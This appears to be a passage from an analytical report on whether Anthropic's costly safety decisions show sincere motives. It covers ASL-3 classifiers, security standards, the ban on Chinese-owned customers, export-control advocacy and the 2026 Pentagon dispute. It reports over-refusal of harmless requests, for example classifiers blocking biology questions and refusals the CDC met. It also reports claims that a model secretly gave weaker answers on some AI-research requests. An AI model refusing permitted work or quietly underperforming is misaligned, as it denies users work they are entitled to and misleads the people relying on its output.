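The classifiers also lost Anthropic some goodwill among users with harmless questions. The prototype that the outside testers attacked would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues reduced refusals by giving the classifiers many more examples of harmless requests and adjusting the threshold for blocking. A later version covering the same CBRN topics refused about 1.7% of traffic. The version limited to chemical weapons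 produced the 0.38-point increase in refusals, which amounts to 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000 and which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

The rate in actual use was lower still. Cunningham and colleagues report that the earlier generation of classifiers refused 0.073% of requests in its first week on live traffic, and that the successor refused 0.050%. Anthropic advertised the successor as cutting refusals by 87%, but that figure compares it with the January 2025 estimate of a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals. Compared with the earlier system's live rate, the reduction is about a third.

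The average refusal rate understates the effect on biologists, who were the most likely to ask questions that resembled dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers refused a noticeably higher share of chemistry requests than of requests in general. If 1% of Opus 4's traffic concerned biology and every refusal fell within that 1%, an overall refusal rate of 0.073% would mean that the classifiers blocked about 7% of biology requests, enough to drive a laboratory to another supplier. Anthropic limited the loss of such customers by exempting vetted organizations, and biologists without an exemption could still use Sonnet 4. The business at stake was probably small compared with Anthropic's sales to programmers, whom biological-weapons classifiers rarely affect.

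The ASL-3 safeguards were narrow and fairly well accepted compared with later restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers and developers protested within hours that the model would secretly give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI (Fortune, 2026).

### Staff and security

Developing the classifiers took many people's time. The 2025 paper has 43 authors, most of them at Anthropic, and the company invited 405 outsiders to attack the prototype and paid out $95,000. But Anthropic had spent most of this time and money before it decided how to launch Opus 4. A lab deciding whether to switch on a finished system weighs only future costs and benefits, so the earlier spending is evidence about Anthropic's motives when it began the research, in 2024 or before.

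Security probably cost more than the classifiers. In its RSP, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. For every 1,000 employees, that is 52 people, or about $21 million a year if each costs the company $400,000. At the 4.8% overhead, the classifiers would cost that much on 1.3 billion Opus 4 requests. The security controls also take up researchers' time, since a second person has to approve access to the weights and some code changes need extra reviews. Anthropic said its new rules for code did not slow its engineers significantly.

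A lab that cared only about profit would have paid for much of this security anyway. Model weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and ASL-3 security is meant to stop corporate espionage teams as well as terrorists. Large customers also expect suppliers to hold recognized security certificates, several of which Anthropic listed as part of its ASL-3 work. In the model's terms, the security measures had a large gross cost *c* but also a large private benefit *b*, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity than the classifiers, which protect people outside the company and annoy some of its customers.

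### The narrowed security standard

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that it had met the standard. ASL-3 had covered theft by the company's own employees. The revised Responsible Scaling Policy covers only "basic" insiders, defined as people without any access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time.

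Critics objected the day after the launch. They could not tell how many employees the exception covered, but thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers often work through an insider's account, so the critics also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against them if it did not have to defend against insiders. The timing made them suspect that Anthropic had found it could not meet the old standard. In that case it might have broken its own policy for a time, because the RSP requires ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic cannot rule out that a model needs it. They acknowledged possible innocent explanations, such as temporary extra measures that kept the company in compliance until the rule changed.

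Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that amateurs trying to build weapons were unlikely to get a model by stealing it, so a weaker defense against insiders added little to the risk that had triggered ASL-3. It also argued that the danger behind another RSP threshold, for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, did not depend on theft. Anthropic promised to keep strengthening its insider protections. It also publishes a log of changes to the policy, and the critics had found this change there.

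The critics replied that thieves might want the weights for many reasons, and that a stolen model could spread to people who would misuse it. Their strongest argument was that ASL-3 security would also have to protect every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, including some that could speed up AI research considerably. At least one critic thought the lower standard was defensible for weapons risks but too weak for AI research.

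Anthropic has not explained why it changed the standard when it did, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right about compliance. A sincere lab would also have dropped the old standard if meeting it would have been expensive and done little for safety. But a requirement is only a weak commitment if the company can lower it a week before having to meet it, and Anthropic rewrote the RSP far more extensively in February 2026. Anthropic can also claim less credit for meeting the standard because it chose how high to set it.

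### After OpenAI did the same

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Opus 4 launched, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It therefore treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, a category in its safety policy that triggers extra safeguards. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed out that OpenAI had never done this before. OpenAI then did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, as that model's system card records. OpenAI's safeguards also resemble Anthropic's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a lightweight filter to identify conversations about sensitive topics and sends only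 those to a more compute-intensive classifier.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision as an example for other developers. If most of them follow it, the precaution will become a normal cost of selling advanced models and will no longer be evidence of a developer's motives.

In May, no rival had announced a comparable step, so OpenAI's later decision does not change what Anthropic expected to lose. Critics of the security change judged that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold and had much weaker protections. A biologist whom Claude refused could turn to either model. Anthropic may have guessed that others would soon follow, but it could not be sure.

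OpenAI's decision is, however, evidence of how a more commercial lab behaves under the same pressures. Eight weeks is too short to build such a system from nothing, so OpenAI had probably been preparing its safeguards before Opus 4 came out. Both companies had published safety policies in 2023, had models approaching the same danger, and had reason to fear the scandal if someone used one of its models to make a weapon. Suppose an observer started with even odds that Anthropic was sincere, and thought in May that 90% of sincere labs and 40% of profit-only labs would have activated the safeguards. The activation would raise the observer's probability that Anthropic was sincere to 69%. If OpenAI's decision then persuaded the observer that 60% of profit-only labs would have done the same, that probability would fall to 60%. An observer who also considered OpenAI sincere would have less reason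 to revise the estimate.

Even after July, OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls its policy required for "High" models, whereas Anthropic had published a detailed account of its own. An outside review of the launch, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticized this omission but added that the standard was so vague that nobody outside OpenAI could have checked such a claim. Going first also gave Anthropic practice in running the system on live traffic and some credit as the leader, both of which add to *b*. By January 2026 it could guard Opus 4's traffic with about 1% more computing power, so a lab that cared only about profit would have little reason to switch the classifiers off.

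## Refusing Chinese-owned customers and backing chip export controls

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling Claude to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. It had also spent much of that year urging the US government to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, which led to a public quarrel with Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips. Anthropic defends both positions on national security grounds. It gave a rough estimate of the revenue it lost from the customer ban. Its support for chip controls cost it no sales but risked alienating a supplier it might need.

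### The ownership rule

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited the use of Claude in China, but Chinese companies still got access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) sets out a new rule based on who controls a customer as well as where the customer is. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer use Claude.

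The rule covers any organization that is more than 50% owned, directly or through other companies, by companies based in a country Anthropic does not support. Anthropic gave that threshold as one example of control, so a smaller stake might also count if it lets the owner run the company. The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately and also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies affected. OpenAI had restricted developers in China the year before, but no major American AI company had publicly excluded customers because of who owned them.

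Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever its managers would prefer. A subsidiary abroad might therefore use Claude to build tools for the Chinese military. Anthropic also worried that Chinese companies could improve their own models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and then compete commercially with American companies around the world.

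### What Anthropic expected to lose

When Anthropic announced the ban in September 2025, one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that it would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as TRT World and others reported. In February 2026, Amodei put the sum at "several hundred million dollars" in a statement on Anthropic's website. Both phrases could describe the same amount, since $300 million roughly fits each, or the later one could include more months of lost sales. But Amodei was then in a dispute with the Pentagon and was citing the ban as proof that Anthropic had acted against its short-term interest for the country's sake, so he had reason to use the larger-sounding phrase. The September figure is better evidence of what Anthropic expected. Both figures come from the company, and neither has independent confirmation.

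Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which summarized the company's S-1, its prospectus for selling shares. But revenue was growing so fast that the annual total is a poor guide to the company's size that September. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That was 1,206% more than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), so revenue in the first nine months of 2025 must have been about $2.55 billion. The first half of 2025 accounted for $1.16 billion of that, which leaves about $1.39 billion for the third quarter, or $5.5 billion at an annual rate.

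| Assumed loss over a year | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of revenue at the third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| $300 million | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| $500 million | 10.9% | 9.0% |

TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions* reported that Amodei later said the loss had been a significant share of revenue at the time. That description fits the middle row but is somewhat too strong for the first.

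Lost revenue overstates lost profit, however, because Anthropic no longer had to pay for the computing that served these customers. If serving them had cost 60 cents for every dollar they paid, losing $300 million in sales would have reduced profit by $120 million. Anthropic could also sell the freed capacity to someone else. That summer it was so short of computing power that it announced weekly limits on heavy users of its coding tool.

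Growth, by contrast, raises the estimate of lost revenue. Had Chinese-owned customers stayed at 5% of revenue, they would have brought in about $1.8 billion of Anthropic's roughly $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. In September 2025 Anthropic surely expected to grow, but it could hardly have counted on growing that much, so most of the $1.8 billion is clear only in hindsight.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for international firms in China for 15 years, told the news agency AFP that the immediate commercial effect "may be modest", because American AI companies already faced barriers in China and the large Chinese groups were choosing local models. Hughes (2025), summarizing a *Financial Times* report in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*, wrote that Anthropic knew it would lose some business to rivals. Within hours of Anthropic's announcement,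 the Chinese AI company Zhipu offered Claude users a kit for switching to its own model, with 20 million free tokens and a developer package at a fraction of Claude's price.

### A ban with holes

In 2026 the *Financial Times* found that, despite the ban, several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had continued to use Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds, and Anthropic moved to close the gaps, as Free Press Journal reported. If Anthropic expected many customers to get around the ban, it expected to lose less than the figure it gave publicly.

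In its S-1, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic did not identify these customers, and the total covers every kind of violation, probably including AI labs from any country that trained their models on Claude's answers. If only a quarter of the money came from Chinese-owned companies, it would be $400 million to $600 million, more than Anthropic first said the ban would cost.

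A lab that cared only about its image could announce a ban, take the credit and enforce it slowly. Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations in August and September 2026, nearly a year after the ban and shortly before it published its S-1. The share sale may partly explain the timing, since investors and regulators would have asked about prohibited customers. But these customers are also hard to catch. Some return under new accounts, and Anthropic records the revenue from each before it discovers the violation. The company warned investors in its prospectus that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Understating risks in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the warning is better evidence of the expected cost than of the motive.

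### What Anthropic gained from the ban

Some of the customers Anthropic turned away were also competitors. If a Chinese AI company paid Anthropic $5 million for answers, trained a cheaper model on them, and took $50 million of sales from Anthropic over the next few years, Anthropic would be better off without that customer even if it cared nothing about national security. Many Chinese developers sell models abroad at low prices, so this kind of copying, called distillation, is a commercial threat. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its S-1 that copying could let competitors launch cheaper products and replicate Claude's abilities without its safety controls.

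Distillation alone does not explain why the ban is so broad. To protect its models, Anthropic could have excluded only Chinese companies that develop AI. The ban also covers Chinese-owned manufacturers, game studios and shops that would never train a rival to Claude, and a lab that wanted only profit would have had reason to keep them as customers. Anthropic's security argument does cover them, because any Chinese company can come under pressure from the state. A broad ban is also easier to enforce, because Anthropic can check who owns a company more easily than what it does with Claude's answers, especially in groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance, where only some of the businesses develop AI.

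The ban also helped Anthropic politically. American politicians of both parties worry about Chinese access to American technology, and within six months Amodei was citing the ban as evidence of patriotism. The ban may also have reduced Anthropic's legal risk. The company told investors that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, and that failing to keep foreign governments away from its models could bring penalties and damage its reputation. By acting early, it gave up business that it might have had to give up later.

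These benefits probably did not offset the full cost, at least in the first year. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI and Google faced the same risk of distillation and the same politicians, and neither had announced such a ban before Anthropic did. If 60% of sincere labs and 30% of profit-only labs in Anthropic's position would have adopted the ban, an observer who started at even odds would put the probability of sincerity at 67%. The case is stronger than the delay of the first Claude in one respect, because Anthropic estimated the loss on the day it announced the decision, not years later.

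### What US chip controls restrict

Since 2022 the United States has required companies to get a license to export advanced AI chips to China, in order to slow China's development of advanced AI and its military uses. Companies need tens of thousands of these chips to train a leading model, and many more to serve it to customers. The controls apply to chips above certain performance limits, and Nvidia designed weaker versions for China that stayed under those limits. When the government tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, which is slow at training models but has fast memory that makes it good at running them.

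In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few of them.

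In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, or exceed half the quantity shipped to them. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, independent laboratories in the US had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the US on the way to China.

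By 11 May 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Anthropic had cut off both companies eight months earlier, and the Pentagon lists both as having ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the licenses, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

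Approved chips did not necessarily reach China. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the government records marked the chips "Approved, not shipped". China was also restricting imports to encourage its companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that it had stopped shipping them. Jensen Huang, who had led the company for more than three decades, had stepped down the week before amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips Chinese firms use remotely.

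The US government had closed much of that remote route on 16 November with rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centers serving Chinese customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Like Anthropic's ban, the rules depend on who the customer is, not only where the chips are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four days later that older chips needed no further restrictions, so the administration had not returned to the strict controls that Anthropic wanted.

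### The quarrel with Nvidia

Anthropic had argued for strict controls throughout these changes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones at a reportedly low cost, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay that month. He expected the most advanced models to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, so controls could decide whether China kept pace with the United States.

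In April 2025 Anthropic supported a Biden administration rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The company proposed making parts of the rule stricter and giving the government more money to catch smugglers. It cited cases of people hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps or packing them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales" and said that American companies should concentrate on innovation. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

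In June, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of thinking AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should develop it. Amodei denied saying anything like that and called the accusation a lie.

Huang's objection to the controls was more substantial than his remarks about Amodei. He argued that shutting American companies out of China would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers, which would use the revenue to grow stronger. Kessler similarly argued that controlled sales under the H200 rule would strengthen American technology. China's reluctance to admit the chips gives this some support, since a government that turns away better foreign chips must expect its own industry to catch up. But Chinese companies still sought licenses for millions of American chips, so they evidently did not think domestic ones were good enough yet. Nvidia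 had billions of dollars in sales at stake, which is a reason to examine Huang's argument closely but does not make it wrong.

### Whether Anthropic lost an ally

On 18 November 2025, five months after Huang's remarks in Paris, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips. Anthropic therefore did not lose Nvidia as an ally over their quarrel.

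Anthropic's purchases of Nvidia-based computing then grew much larger. Between May and October 2026 it agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for access to Nvidia chips, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported from the S-1. It also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The deals total up to $206.5 billion, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion. Only some of that money reaches Nvidia, but Anthropic clearly had no trouble getting its chips.

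The outcome does not show what Anthropic expected to lose when it criticized Nvidia in the spring of 2025. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill and could have favored friendlier customers. But Anthropic was less vulnerable to this than most labs because it also ran Claude on chips designed by Amazon and Google, its two largest investors. Those chips compete with Nvidia's, so Nvidia had a strong reason to win Anthropic's business whatever Amodei said about China. Someone forecasting calmly in 2025 would probably have expected Anthropic to lose much less from the quarrel than from the customer ban.

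Anthropic continued the criticism after Nvidia's investment gave it more to lose by doing so. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In his February statement he again mentioned Anthropic's support for strong controls, as Free Press Journal reported. Publicly criticizing an investor is better evidence of conviction than criticizing a supplier Anthropic used less. But Nvidia would have gained little by punishing one of its fastest-growing customers, and Amodei must have known that.

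### Weaker rivals and more chips

Anthropic could also profit from the export controls it supported. Chinese developers compete with it, often at much lower prices, and with fewer chips they would have worse models and less capacity to serve customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it had no market there to lose if Beijing retaliated, whereas Nvidia stood to lose billions.

Controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the November 2026 rules on remote access could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress replied that the rules would not reduce Nvidia's revenue because there was already a backlog of demand. If she is right, other customers will buy the chips that data centers serving China would have bought. Anthropic, one of those customers, told investors that it competes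 for computing power with much richer companies, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported.

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, so export controls that lowered its costs by even 1% would have saved it $73 million that year. Nobody has shown that the controls lowered them by that much, and the chips China wanted in 2025 were weaker than those Anthropic was buying. Still, the possible saving was large compared with the harm from being mocked by Huang. In the model's terms, *b* could easily have exceeded *c*, so a lab that cared only about profit might have supported the controls as loudly as Anthropic did.

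The security argument for export controls is that chips are one of the few parts of AI development that governments can control. People can copy software and research ideas in minutes, but only a few factories can make the best chips. If China had fewer of them, its army and police would have weaker AI and American labs would have a longer lead, making it easier for a careful lab to delay a dangerous model without being overtaken. Someone who believes this has good reason to support controls even if they are unprofitable. But the controls also weakened Anthropic's competitors, so its support for them reveals little about whether security or commercial advantage mattered more to the company.

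### Conduct that would separate the motives

The H200 rule's conditions protected American supply, so a lab that wanted only more chips for itself would have had less reason to object to the sales once the conditions were in place. Amodei attacked the sales anyway, days after the rule took effect. This suggests he wasn't only trying to secure chips for his own lab, provided he believed that the government would enforce the conditions. He could still have wanted to weaken Chinese rivals, because 879,868 more chips would help them even if every American buyer got what it ordered.

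A lab motivated by security and one motivated by rivalry would choose different policies when the customer is not a competitor. A lab worried about rivals would care most about chips for DeepSeek, Alibaba and other AI developers. A lab worried about security would object just as much to sales to a Chinese weapons institute that never sells a model. It would also support restrictions that hurt its own partners. Anthropic did this to some extent in April 2025, when it supported a rule that would have limited the foreign data centers that American cloud companies, including its investors, wanted to build. However, the rule would also have constrained rival labs that wanted to build abroad, and Anthropic had no large foreign data centers of its own.

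A lab that wanted controls for safety reasons should also accept them on its own products. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, but Anthropic did not choose that. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be Anthropic asking for rules on its own models that cost it sales abroad, or using some of the lead that chip controls gave it to release models more slowly.

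Anthropic's dealings with other authoritarian governments show the limits of its stated principle. In July 2025 *Wired* published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. On 2 September, two days before the ban on Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The cases differ in that an investor with a small stake cannot use Claude to build weapons, and Qatar is an American ally. But Gulf capital was worth far more to Anthropic than its Chinese customers. A company that gives up a few hundred million dollars for one principle but won't give up billions for a related one may still be sincere, with a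 *v* between the two amounts.

Anthropic's support for chip controls adds little evidence of sincerity beyond the customer ban. If 90% of sincere labs and 70% of profit-only labs in its position would have backed the controls, an observer who initially thought Anthropic equally likely to be either would now put the probability of sincerity at 56%. This evidence also overlaps with the stronger evidence from the ban, since a lab that wanted to hold back Chinese competitors would have had reason to do both.

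## Refusing the Pentagon's terms of use

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the company two days earlier how he would punish a refusal, and he carried out most of the threat within a week. Anthropic therefore knew far more about what it stood to lose than it had when it delayed the first Claude. The refusal also won it admirers and new users, and by April its revenue run rate had more than doubled, but most of that growth is weak evidence of what Anthropic expected in February.

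### A contract with two exclusions

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic supplied the military with Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the one for its ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

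In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. On surveillance, he wrote that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address. An AI system could, for example, combine thousands of records that agencies may lawfully obtain one at a time into a detailed picture of someone's life. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

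In January Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have broken a rule that applied to all its competitors. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million, the contract itself would have earned Anthropic about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion revenue run rate it reported in February.

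### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars its products from defense procurement, and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it or any other federal agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that this would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

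Amodei announced the refusal on 26 February. He said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he said he "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, because some uses would undermine democratic values and others were beyond what current AI could do safely.

President Trump replied the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Under that ban, a defense contractor could not have used Claude even for work unrelated to defense, such as writing its marketing copy.

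Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). OpenAI said its agreement had protections against the same two uses. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff, which leaked within days. The deal limited what Anthropic's refusal could achieve, since the military could now turn to another leading model. Hegseth had all but predicted this on 24 February. Anthropic could therefore expect its refusal to keep Claude out of surveillance and weapons, and perhaps to make other companies and Congress pay attention to the question, but not to keep other AI out for long.

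The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two separate laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day, and the talks failed. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes CNBC, the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

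### Two restrictions or many

Anthropic says the dispute was about two uses, but Michael has described much wider restrictions. On CNBC in November 2026, he said Anthropic's terms prevented the military from using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. He argued that because defense contractors do this work, a supplier that forbids it is a risk to the whole supply chain.

The documents on the contract support Anthropic's count. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, reports that Amodei's emails, which came out in court, consistently ruled out the same two uses. Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had offered to drop most of its other restrictions. Michael may have been describing the terms as they stood before the talks, or he may read the ban on autonomous weapons broadly. Software that manages a battle could pass targets straight to a weapon,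 so a cautious contractor might avoid using Claude for the whole system.

Michael also objected to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. He said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. He called this an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy. But to a commander, having to call a supplier in the middle of an attack would still feel like needing its approval.

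Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, so the model can be stricter than the contract. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met such refusals in 2025 while using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Claude Gov had fewer safeguards, and Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that the company could neither see how the military used the model nor change it once deployed. If Michael's staff met refusals in their daily work, the contract terms alone would understate the restrictions they faced.

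Outsiders have few other firsthand accounts. The military blogger CDR Salamander, whose post *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026) presents Michael's side, conceded that neither side had given many specific details. On the evidence available, Anthropic had refused two uses by February, and Michael's longer list describes either an earlier stage of the talks or a broad reading of those two uses.

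### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had designated it under two laws. Lin's court heard the challenges to the designation under a 2010 procurement statute, to Trump's order and to Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

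Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her in March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against letting judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

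Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system. Government lawyers had mostly abandoned the claim that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery, and argued instead that they could not trust the company. The government kept seeking a contract and later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's cyber-capable model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, observers expected the government to appeal.

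The ruling did not change the Pentagon's position. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made conciliatory-sounding remarks about Anthropic, and Michael responded on 3 September by reaffirming the blacklist. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the disagreement as a sign of division in the administration. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael applied the label to the defense industry as well as the department.

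On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training restrictions into Claude as manipulation, whether or not the company meant any harm. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might fail when needed. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

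Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The three judges had shown similar leanings in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and that Henderson attacked Hegseth's decision.

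The rulings leave Anthropic shut out of defense work but free to sell to the rest of the government. They settle little about Anthropic's motive, because Lin examined why the government had acted, and the D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic's reasons made no difference under the 2018 law.

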